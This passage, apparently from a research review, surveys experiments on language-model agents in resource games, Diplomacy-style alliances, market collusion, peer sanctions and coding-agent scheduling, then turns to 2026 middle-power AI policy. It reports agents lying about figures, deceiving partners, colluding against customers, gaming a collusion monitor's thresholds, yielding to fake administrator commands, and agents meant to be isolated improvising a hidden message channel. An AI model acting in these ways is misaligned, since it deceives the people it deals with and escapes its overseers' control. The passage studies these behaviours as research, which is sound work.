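That conclusion is right for the single round the students played, but it doesn't follow in a game of twelve rounds. If everyone takes as much as possible in the last round, each earns 10 from a full pool. In the eleventh round, a king who finds 75 left earns 25 by taking it all. Taking only 15 earns the king 20 in that round and 10 in the last, for a total of 30.

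A single peasant can save the pool. If the other two take 30 each in the eleventh round, the third can take nothing and leave 60. The king then earns 25 over the two rounds if it leaves the 60 alone and 20 if it takes it. The third peasant also earns 25, instead of 10 from joining the rush. This works only if the king looks ahead, and the GPT-4o-mini king would have taken the 60.

GPT-4o's groups survived because neither the king nor the peasants assumed the worst. In one run, the king took nothing in the first round and explained that it wanted to encourage the peasants to hold back. The peasants took 12 each. In the last round, the king wrote that sustainability no longer mattered and took far more.

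When kings could lie, those played by the first six models announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. The false figure was usually too low, which could lead peasants to take less. The peasants had been told in their instructions that the king's figure might be false. Lying had no clear effect on how long the pool lasted, since the difference of 0.7 rounds could be due to chance, but the king's average share of what the peasants left rose from 56 to 65 percent.

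### How much the results can support

In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, human kings took about $48 on average, which is between GPT-5's 26 and Llama's 60. Borah uses a human average of 18.16 and concludes that GPT-4o's king, which took 17.40 in the first round, behaved most like a human one. That average includes only what the human kings took beyond the ordinary limit of $30. Even with the corrected average, the comparison is weak evidence about character, because the human kings had no future rounds to protect.

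Five runs is a small sample, and it may amount to fewer than five independent tests because Borah set the models to choose their most likely response each time. In several games, all five runs lasted exactly the same number of rounds. With more randomness, GPT-4o's groups survived the king in four of five runs instead of all five.

The survival rate also counts a sensible last move as a failure, because a run survives only if at least 12 is left in the pool after the twelfth round, when the pool no longer has any use. DeepSeek's two failures with a king who could lie both came in that final round. A king who preserves the pool for eleven rounds and then empties it is scored the same as one who destroys it at once. The number of rounds survived is a fairer measure, and for the first six models it fell less than the survival rate did, by 29, 62 and 67 percent.

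All four agents in a group used the same model, so it is hard to tell whether a group failed because of its king or its peasants. GPT-5's king might have done better with GPT-4o's trusting peasants, or might have exploited them. The tested models are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026. They also differed greatly from one another, so it is risky to assume that newer models would behave the same way.

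### Testing resistance

The peasants in SovSim could not talk to each other, punish the king or form a coalition. They could take more after the king had been greedy, but this hurt them as well. SovSim therefore measures what happens when nobody can restrain a powerful agent, and it cannot show whether weaker agents would resist if they had the means.

An experiment on resistance could keep the king but let the peasants pay to limit how much he takes. Before the king chooses, each peasant could privately pay 1, and if at least two paid, the king could take no more than 30 that round. In the worked example, without the limit, the king takes 66 and each peasant gets 7.25. With it, the two who pay get 15.25 each and the third gets 16.25, so all three peasants gain, but each would do best if the other two paid. The boss game shows how long groups last when the limit is free and automatic.

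Some groups could first exchange private messages, as Cason and Mui's responders did, and others could send messages that the king could read. The king could also offer one peasant a bribe, but under SovSim's payoffs this would rarely be worthwhile. The limit lowers the king's payoff by only 3 in that round, while a peasant whose payment is decisive would want more than 8 to withhold it. If the king kept the full value of everything he took, instead of a third, the limit would lower his payoff by 27 and the bribe would be well worth offering. Researchers would need a change like this to test whether a coalition of agents can survive an attempt to divide it.

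Researchers could also mix models within a group and have people play the same twelve rounds. By recording who paid in each round, they could distinguish groups that never tried to limit the king from groups that fell one payment short.

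## Alliances among AI players in strategy games

Unlike the peasants in SovSim, who had no way to join forces against the king, AI agents in strategy games with three or more players can form alliances, though usually nothing forces them to keep their word. In recent games, language-model agents made deals readily and kept about half to three quarters of their promises. Researchers know much less about whether weaker players use such deals to stop whoever is winning.

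### The alliance dilemma

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the others lose. Two players therefore have nothing to negotiate about, but with three, two can gain at the third's expense if they trust each other. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) tested whether reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards, could form such alliances.

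In one game, called Matching, three players each choose A or B. If all three choose the same letter, they share a prize of 1 equally. Otherwise, the two who match split the prize and the third gets nothing. Suppose one player always chooses A.

| Player 1 and player 2 choose | Stubborn player gets | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B and A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
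| A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B and B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Players 1 and 2 earn the most together if both choose B, but a player who chooses B alone gets nothing. Choosing A is never worse, and it is better unless the partner is certain to choose B. The learning agents therefore drifted toward A and each ended up with a third.

Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma, in which two players would gain by cooperating, given how everyone else plays, but fear or greed stops them. In Matching, the obstacle is fear. In the opposite game, Odd One Out, the player whose choice differs from the other two wins everything. If one player always chooses A, the other two could take turns choosing B and each win half the time. The learning agents were too greedy to take turns and both learned to choose B every time, so the third player won everything. Of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games,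 54 percent contained an alliance dilemma.

Learning agents also failed to cooperate in a longer game called Gifting, in which each of three players starts with five chips. On each turn, a player gives one of its chips to someone else or throws it away, and whoever ends with the most chips wins. Two players who swap chips will beat the third, but each would do even better by accepting a chip and giving nothing back. Agents that learned independently soon stopped giving, and all three tied. When one agent was replaced with a program that copied its partner's behavior, the partner learned to give.

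Hughes and colleagues then let agents propose contracts that named a partner and an action for each side. If two agents proposed the same contract, the program forced both to carry it out. Two agents that could sign contracts now regularly beat a third that could not. In another version, an agent could break its contract but lost one point for doing so, as much as it would earn by winning a game alone. Untrained agents play at random, so they broke contracts and lost points, which could have put them off contracts altogether. To prevent this, the researchers had to make the agents sign some contracts during training. The agents then learned to trade chips, though less than when contracts were binding.

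All three players in Gifting started out equal, so there was no dominant agent for the alliances to restrain. Instead, two players used the contracts to shut out the third. Contracts make alliances possible without determining whom the allies will turn against.

Agents that meet only one opponent at a time cannot gang up on anyone. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) paired agents at random and had each choose to play hawk or dove. All 300 populations formed a dominance hierarchy, and experienced agents passed theirs on to newcomers.

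### Punishing broken agreements in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a harder test of alliances. Seven players represent the great powers of Europe, and the first to control more than half of the map's 34 supply centers wins. A unit usually needs another unit's support to drive out a defender. Players therefore try to agree on moves before revealing them simultaneously, but the rules let them break these agreements.

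In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied Diplomacy agents that had learned from human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. The agents negotiated by signing contracts rather than talking in ordinary language. Each contract covered only the next turn, and the two sides either promised not to attack each other or specified every move both would make. When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't.

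Kramár and colleagues then added "deviators", which signed contracts but chose their moves as if only the other side had to comply. The most effective deviators won two to three times as often as honest agents. The researchers tried two defenses. Some agents refused to deal with a deviator for the rest of the game. Others punished it, judging each move by their own chance of winning minus the deviator's.

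Suppose a punisher can choose between two moves. One gives it a 22 percent chance of winning and the deviator 30 percent, for a score of −8. The other gives it 18 percent and the deviator 20 percent, for a score of −2. The punisher chooses the second move, even though this lowers its own chance of winning.

When punishers outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the punishers. The researchers also tuned a deviator to do as well as possible against six punishers. It learned to break a contract only when it had a lot to gain and the others were too weak to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7 percent of its contracts and won only 1.0 to 1.7 percent more often than a punisher.

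Punishment therefore made agents almost completely honest, but this depended on the punishers being programmed to punish even when it hurt them. If they could choose, each would be tempted to leave the punishing to others, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers was not fully stable. The threat also worked only while the others were strong enough to carry it out, so an agent that became strong enough to ignore retaliation, the kind a coalition most needs to restrain, had the least reason to keep its promises. With peace contracts, the tuned deviator first broke its word around turn 82, in games that lasted about 101 turns, and it won 53 percent of the games in which it did so.

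### Deals between language models

Language models can negotiate in ordinary language without special training. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,100 games in which four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and the first to reach their goal wins. Players can hold private conversations and send troops to help each other, but nothing enforces their deals.

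In games among AI players, agents won 22.2 percent of the time under normal conditions and 12.3 percent when they could not negotiate but their opponents still could. The drop reflects the disadvantage of being left out of opponents' deals. It does not show that negotiation helps everyone, since only one player can win.

The table compares a mix of six models, the strongest of those models, and 40 people from a university who played 82 games against AI opponents.

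| Player | Negotiations that led to a deal | Agreements kept | Negotiations with a deceptive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of models | 94.0% | 70.2% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 77.7% | 31.2% |
| Humans | 83.5% | 65.4% | Not measured |

O'Neill and colleagues identified deception from the agents' written reasoning, which they did not have for humans. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived its partners more often than the average model but also kept more of its agreements, so an agent can mislead a partner without breaking a deal.

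Agents won more games when the researchers told them to deceive others where necessary. The share of their negotiations that involved deception rose from 21.1 to 83.0 percent, the share of agreements they kept fell from 70.6 to 62.2 percent, and their win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 percent. Agents told to deal with only one partner kept 77.0 percent of their agreements and won 16.7 percent of their games, although that drop in wins could be due to chance. Opponents could have attacked or shunned agents that lied, but they evidently did not do so enough to cancel the advantage of lying.

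Language models were less reliable in Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked the promises of four models over eight games each, using another language model to judge whether each promise was kept. On average, the models broke between 35 and 51 percent of their promises. The table shows how often they broke each kind of promise.

| Promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
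|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| To stay neutral | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| To attack together | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| To support a unit | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

All four models were much better at keeping promises to leave someone alone than promises to help. This matters for coalitions because players who want to stop a stronger one have to attack together and support each other's units. But some of the broken promises were probably mistakes, because the models often gave orders that the rules did not allow and had particular trouble with support orders.

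### When players can only attack or wait

Negotiation is harder to study in a complicated game, where a player may lose for many reasons. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler one. In each period, every player chooses to attack or do nothing, and the game ends in war as soon as anyone attacks. A player does best by attacking while the others do nothing, second best if there is peace, third best if everyone attacks, and worst by doing nothing while someone else attacks. Chupilkin ran 320 games with four models, 80 in each version. No game lasted more than ten periods, but the players knew about this limit in only one version.

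| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three players | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
| Two players who know the game lasts ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

Part of the increase with three players comes from having one more player who might attack. But the share of players who attacked also rose, from about 49 percent in the two-player games to 62 percent in the three-player games.

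Cooperation collapsed completely once the players knew when the game would end. In the last period, a player does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. If both expect war in period ten, neither has a reason to hold back in period nine, and the same argument applies to every earlier period. Several models wrote out this reasoning before attacking. An alliance with a known end date could break down in the same way.

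Surprisingly, most of the improvement from messages came before anyone had read one. Players could read each other's messages only from the second period on, but nearly all the wars began in the first. The players seem to have held back because they expected to be able to talk, rather than because of what the other player told them.

The choice of model mattered even more than the rules. Across all four versions, GPT-5's games ended in war 96.3 percent of the time, compared with 32.5 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet. In the two-player version, Sonnet went to war only when the games had a known end point.

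These results cannot show whether agents would form alliances. A player in Chupilkin's game cannot choose whom to attack, so two players have no way to unite against the third. The three-player games were also played without messages.

### Do they unite against the leader?

None of these studies measures how often weaker players ally against the leader. Balance-of-power theory predicts that they will, but players can form many alliances without directing any at the leader. In *Cooperate to Compete*, players would also find it hard to identify the leader, because they hide their goals and can see only the territories they hold or border.

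The closest measurement comes from Diplomacy, where Duffy and colleagues had the models rate their relationships with each other, from enemy to ally. These ratings usually worsened as a player grew stronger. The researchers describe this result in two ways, once as the others' view of the growing player and once as the growing player's view of the others, so it could mean either that the others turned against the leader or that the leader became hostile to everyone. Even if the others did come to dislike the leader, they may not have acted together against it.

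OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other players while it grew. It scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2 when players couldn't send messages, but only 0.65 more when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that these good relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies. If so, negotiation restrained a strong player without any coalition against it. But the gap may have narrowed because Kimi-K2 gained more than o3 from being able to send messages.

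The technology publication Every staged Diplomacy games between AI models, and its article *would your llm ever lie to you* describes one in which a coalition formed against the leading player. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, seemed close to winning, o3 organized the others to stop it. But o3 also secretly protected Germany from elimination, and then won the game itself. This is a single game, but it shows that models can organize such a coalition, and that the coalition's organizer can become the next threat.

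A coalition of AI agents may also be easy to break. In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues made six players treat Turkey as an enemy and asked the model playing Turkey to win them over. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy rarely worked. Lies worked 11 percent of the time, and fake administrator commands worked 31 percent of the time. Turkey was under attack, not dominant, and its six opponents all used the same small model, Mistral-Small. Stronger models might not be fooled. But if the members of a coalition share a weakness, a dominant agent could exploit it in all of them without bribing any of them.

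Elimination games let weaker players remove a strong one more directly. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) ran 999 games in which seven models held private talks and then voted one player out, repeating this five times until two remained. The eliminated players then chose the winner. GPT-5.5, the strongest player, won 68 of its 152 games (45 percent), compared with about 14 percent for an average player, which suggests that the others did not reliably unite against it.

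This is some evidence against automatic balancing, but the players had anonymous names, so nobody knew at the start which one was GPT-5.5. A skilled player could also avoid looking dangerous. Murphy did not measure whether players tried to vote out whoever seemed strongest. The published records include private conversations, votes and the reasons for them, so other researchers could check this.

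Murphy found that models were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other companies' models to vote for a finalist from their own company. Agents can also form blocs around labels that researchers give them. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a leader election in which one agent tried to unite a "GPT front" against a coalition led by Qwen models. The agent was a Qwen model, but the researchers had told it that it was a Gemma. Such loyalties could help weaker agents coordinate, but could also lead them to support a dominant agent from their own family.

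*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) comes closer to the problem of restraining a powerful ally. Adl and Williams ran 3,604 games in which eight models played out the dispute over American attempts to acquire Greenland. All eight models acted more aggressively when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. Adl and Williams point out that NATO members may all object to such pressure while each hopes that another will confront the United States. But a single player represented NATO, so the game could not show whether its members would overcome this free riding.

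A better test would let several weaker agents see who is ahead, talk privately and choose whom to attack. Researchers would also need to compare how often the leader is attacked with how often that would happen by chance, since a player with more territory has more neighbors to fight. Weaker agents need to both cooperate and coordinate against a stronger one, and language models may struggle to coordinate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that they are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward selfishness but surprisingly bad at games that require coordination.

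## Rules and sanctions in groups of language-model agents

When agents in strategy games broke a promise, they usually risked only what the other agents chose to do in response. Researchers have tested two ways to make cooperation among language models more binding: imposing rules and penalties from outside, and letting the agents punish each other or work out their own arrangements. Outside penalties have produced the clearest results so far, but in a market where the problem was two firms cooperating against their customers.

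### Two firms that stop competing

In Cournot competition, firms decide at the same time how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Each firm would earn more if the others produced less, so firms have a reason to collude by holding back output.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran such a market with two products and two firms, each firm played by a language model. One firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they see past prices, outputs and profits, and keep notes from round to round. They can collude by dividing the market, with each firm making only the product that costs it less.

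Suppose each product's price is $100 minus half the number of units sold, as in the earlier experiment the researchers set out to replicate.

| | Units sold of each product | Price | Each firm's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firms compete | 73.3 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| The firms divide the market | 60 | $70 | $1,800 |

Dividing the market takes some restraint. Each firm could earn another $200 in a round by also selling 20 units of its rival's product, but the rival would see this and could do the same.

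### How the governance graph works

To stop the collusion, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used what they call a governance graph. This is a published list of the standings a firm can have, the allowed moves between them and the evidence that triggers each move. A firm can be active, warned, fined, suspended or credited. The system works as follows:

1. A program called the Oracle checks the firms' outputs and market shares against fixed thresholds. It looks for four signs: firms that change their output in the same direction at once, firms whose outputs stay nearly equal for several rounds, a product that one firm dominates, and a firm that concentrates on one product.
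2. If the evidence passes a threshold, the Oracle opens a case.
3. The published rules determine what happens next. An active firm gets a warning, a warned firm gets a fine, and a firm that persists can be suspended.
4. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph allows the move, carries it out and adds it to a permanent log. Fines take 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profits, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a set number of rounds, such as five.
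5. Firms can return to good standing. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm earns a credit after two clean rounds, and can use it to reduce its fine by one level and work its way back to active. It gets no relief while one firm still dominates a product.
6. Before each round, both firms receive a notice with their own standing, the other firm's standing and advice on how to recover.

A fine deters a firm if the fine times the probability of paying it at least equals the gain from colluding. In the example, a firm gains $356 a round by colluding, and the lowest fine would take $630 of its $1,800. That fine deters the firm if it expects to be caught at least 56 percent of the time. With the highest fine, 20 percent is enough.

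### Three versions of the market

The researchers ran the market 90 times each without rules, with a written ban on collusion in the firms' instructions, and with the governance graph. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the firms, in same-model and mixed pairs. Each run received a collusion score from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms' market shares and specialization exceeded the competitive level.

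| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made almost no difference on average, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it (3.60 versus 2.93). Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that unenforced warnings in the instructions often failed to stop agents from colluding.

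Enforcement lowered the average score for all six pairings of models, but knowing the rules was not enough to make the firms obey. The Controller had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because the Oracle watches the same market shares and specialization that determine the score. The notices even advise firms to diversify, which firms could do while still overcharging their customers. If both firms cut their output of both products by 18 percent from the competitive level, the price would rise to $70, just as if they had divided the market. Each would earn $1,582 instead of $1,444, but their market shares would not change, so the run would score 0. The Oracle might notice if both firms made the cut in the same round, but not if they made it gradually. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that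 agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Profits did fall by 16 percent under the enforced rules, but the fines may account for part of that.

The experiment also does not show how much of the improvement came from the fines, because firms under the governance graph received new, specific feedback every round, while those under the written ban saw the same general text. A version with the feedback but no fines would separate the two effects.

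Sanctions outside a simulation also have to reach the right agent. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that a developer could slightly modify a punished model and redeploy it under a new name. A medieval guild could threaten to expel a merchant because the merchant could not come back as someone else. In the simulated market, both firms kept their identities and had no power over the programs that judged them. A dominant agent might be able to ignore the fines or take control of the Oracle, so the experiment shows only what enforcement can do when someone can impose it.

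### When the agents do the punishing

Groups without an outside enforcer have to punish offenders themselves. Researchers often study this with a shared fund. In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, four players can each put up to 20 tokens into the fund per round. In one version, players can then spend a token to take three tokens away from someone else.

The option to punish greatly increases cooperation among people. In earlier human experiments, the average contribution in the final round was about 3 tokens without punishment and 15 with it. Teo reported in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026) that the same option slightly reduced contributions among language models. Teo used six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5. The table gives each model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

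| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment for each token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

Contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens when players could punish each other. One reason may be misdirected punishment. In three of the six models, players who gave more also received more punishment, which the last column shows as a positive number. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at players who gave little, and even its groups contributed slightly less than they did without punishment.

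People sometimes punish generous players in revenge for having been punished themselves. Teo found no sign of this among the models, since being punished in one round did not predict punishing others in the next. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference either.

The comparison with people has some weaknesses. When nobody could punish, the models contributed much more than people did. This left less room for punishment to help, but it does not explain why contributions fell. Teo also warns that the models' choice of whom to punish varied a lot with the wording and that this result needs replication. Some of the models' answers were unreadable, and the program counted them as no punishment.

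In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with other small models. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by about half of each player's endowment. Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

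Small changes to the instructions can affect behavior as much as the rules of such games do. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. Results from a few small models are therefore a poor guide to how language models in general will behave.

### Choosing to live under sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven agents choose between two groups in each of 15 rounds. Each group had its own shared fund, but only one had sanctions. Its members could pay a token to give another member one token or take away three. The table shows the results for some of the models and for people who faced the same choice in an earlier experiment.

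| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Models not trained to reason at length before answering mostly chose sanctions and cooperated well. The reasoning models contributed less. Agents played by OpenAI's o1-mini often wrote that giving nothing was the best choice when nobody could punish them, and contributions in their groups eventually fell to zero. Some OpenAI models drew a similar conclusion when playing peasants in SovSim.

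All the models rewarded more than they punished, whereas people did the opposite. Rewards can support cooperation among agents that are already willing to cooperate, but they do little to restrain a dominant agent. An agent that can take 15 tokens from the others has little reason to stop for a one-token reward. The agents also received new labels in every round, so they could not recognize repeat offenders or build a reputation for punishing.

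The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. The two punishment studies from 2026 used small models, so they do not show whether the strongest models of late 2026 punish more sensibly. Newer models are, however, more likely to make lasting deals with each other.

### Coding agents that take turns

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) reports such deals, observed in October 2026, among agents that were working on another task. Five coding agents each have to rebuild a computer program from its finished version and its documentation. They share one machine, and can inspect the program, compile their code or run tests only while they have a slot on it. In the basic version, each agent has 25 minutes per task and a budget of 1,000 credits, and the group works through up to four tasks in a row.

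The agents negotiate over the order in which they use the machine:

1. Each agent publicly states which position it wants, for how long, and how much it bids.
2. It explains why it should have that position.
3. The agents can exchange private messages.
4. Each agent votes on the order, and a scheduling program combines the votes.

Kumar and colleagues told the agents to decide mainly by the bids. The agents did so, but some also made lasting arrangements alongside the auction. They promised to return favors, took turns at the front of the queue, and adopted tie-breaking rules that other agents later cited as established. Some gave up a better position to keep an earlier promise, and one agent explained that a commitment has to hold even when keeping it requires a sacrifice.

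The table shows how often four of the eight models did this during the first task, as a percentage of negotiating rounds. Other language models classified the behavior.

| Model | Returning favors | Forming coalitions | Staying loyal to a coalition | Excluding others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 19% | 14% | 11% | 2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 13% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 27% | 6% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 16% | 9% | 6% |

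The other four models, which were older or smaller, formed no coalitions and mostly relied on simple rules, such as letting the shortest job go first. Exclusionary coalitions, in which an agent favors its partner over others whose requests are just as good, were rare. Divide-and-conquer, in which an agent tells different stories to different partners, appeared in less than 1 percent of one model's rounds.

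### What held the arrangements together

Reciprocity, coalitions, loyalty and concern for reputation all disappeared when Kumar and colleagues let GLM-5.3 agents remember only the current round. An agent that forgets who helped it cannot return the favor, so the others cannot expect anything in return for helping it. Models that formed more relationships also sent more private messages. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, formed no relationships even when given more time to reason.

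Even with memory, the arrangements tended to break down. As a run went on, the agents cooperated less, and some groups ended up in bidding wars. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the typical winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits among GLM-5.3 agents and from 300 to 875 among Kimi-K3 agents.

The experiment's design may be part of the cause. The reports that agents wrote after each task encouraged them to drop any strategy that had not completed it. The tasks were so hard that no agent completed one in the first stage, so even a useful deal could look like a failure. Promises of future favors are also worth less when little time remains to collect them. The agents could refuse to deal with a partner who had cheated them, but they had no fines or deposits. Kumar and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents would learn to punish a partner who broke a deal.

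Another version of the experiment gave one agent 500 more credits than the others. Among GLM-5.3 agents, the rich agent came first in 45 percent of rounds while it still had most of its budget, but in only 11 percent once it had spent more than two thirds. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, which formed no coalitions, the rich agent came first in 73 percent of the rounds it took part in. Coalitions may have restrained the rich GLM-5.3 agent, but it also spent its money faster, and Kumar and colleagues do not report that the poorer agents joined forces against it.

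Agents can also develop shared rules outside experiments. Kumar and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an evaluation group, into an incident at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, invented signals such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and pressed each other to keep earlier commitments.

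### Outside rules and homemade ones

The governance graph defines violations clearly and sets penalties large enough to matter, but it can miss any abuse that its designers did not anticipate. The coding agents in SCARCE could make new rules when a new problem came up, but had little means of making a partner follow them. Their arrangements also existed only among models that were able and willing to form them, whereas an outside enforcer does not need the agents to agree with each other.

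Rules set by designers can conflict with arrangements that agents develop themselves. The designers of SCARCE specified an auction, but the agents partly replaced it with favors and turn-taking. Kumar and colleagues have not established whether this left the group as a whole better or worse off. They suggest that if advanced agents form coalitions that simpler ones cannot join, people who use cheaper agents could be at a lasting disadvantage.

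### Coalition or cartel?

Kumar and colleagues point out that two bidders who alternate are doing what companies do when they rig public contracts by agreeing who will win each one. Taking turns is fair if everyone who needs the machine gets a turn. But two agents that would normally bid 300 credits each for the first position both save money if they agree to alternate and bid 50. If they also vote for each other no matter what a third agent bids, that agent loses out even if its job is urgent. Huang and colleagues saw something similar when pairs of agents moved each other ahead in a queue for cheap computing power and left the rest waiting.

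Agents need the same abilities to collude as they do to form a coalition against an abuser. They have to remember who helped, recognize a broken promise, and pass up a quick gain because they expect others to do the same. The firms in the Cournot market did much of this without exchanging messages. Similarly, a medieval merchant guild that could keep its members out of a ruler's city could also run a cartel.

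Idowu and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of telling useful cooperation from harmful collusion. The problem matters to designers of AI systems because the usual remedies for collusion can also block useful cooperation. Removing the agents' memory ended the exclusive deals in SCARCE, but it would also prevent agents from remembering who had abused them. Banning private messages would make it harder to rig bids, but in Cason and Mui's experiments private messages helped the weaker players resist.

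Governments use divide and conquer against cartels through leniency programs, under which the first member to confess escapes punishment. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion, but MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Leniency works because each member fears that another will confess first. A dominant agent can make the same offer to the first member who betrays a coalition against it.

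One way to tell a joint sanction from a cartel is whether the target can end it by changing its conduct or making amends. Genoa lifted its embargo on Tabriz when the ruler promised compensation, and the governance graph specifies how a fined firm can regain good standing. A cartel's customers cannot end it this way, because they are not being punished for anything they did. An overseer could therefore require agents to register their agreements and state whom they target, for what conduct, and how the target can end the dispute. Agents could still invent an offense as a pretext or leave an agreement unregistered, and in SCARCE they made many of their deals in private messages.

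## Middle powers and frontier AI in 2026

In 2026, governments tried to form a coalition on AI. Most were middle powers, such as Canada, Germany and Norway. These countries have money, skilled people and some influence abroad, but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). They face two dominant agents and differ on which they fear more.

### Two countries and everyone else

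The United States and China have about 90 percent of the world's computing power for AI and employ about 70 percent of the top machine learning researchers. Five American companies control about 70 percent of the computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). South Korean government figures for 2025 list 59 notable AI models for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

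The gap in spending is just as wide. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026. In July, the European Union invited bids for up to seven large AI data centers, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping to attract at least €20 billion from investors. Even the full €30 billion is about a twentieth of what the five companies may spend in one year. The first center will probably not operate before mid-2028.

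Most countries therefore depend on American companies for the best models, and the US government can cut off their access. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to end all foreign access to Mythos, then the company's most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. The US government lifted the order within weeks but kept the power to impose it again, according to an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Around the same time, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, even though they could not count on being allowed to buy the best products of the industry they were helping to supply.

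### The Call for Control

In Davos in January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that a country negotiating alone with a hegemon does so from weakness, and that middle powers should act together. Many of their leaders met in February at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, and analysts offered them conflicting advice. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) urged them to compete at using AI in their governments and economies. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, recommended four ways to gain more control over AI, including specializing in one part of the supply chain and aligning with a superpower.

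The first large joint step came on September 21, 2026, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It has 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. Besides Finland and Norway, the countries are Denmark, Iceland, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Estonia, Latvia, Moldova, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

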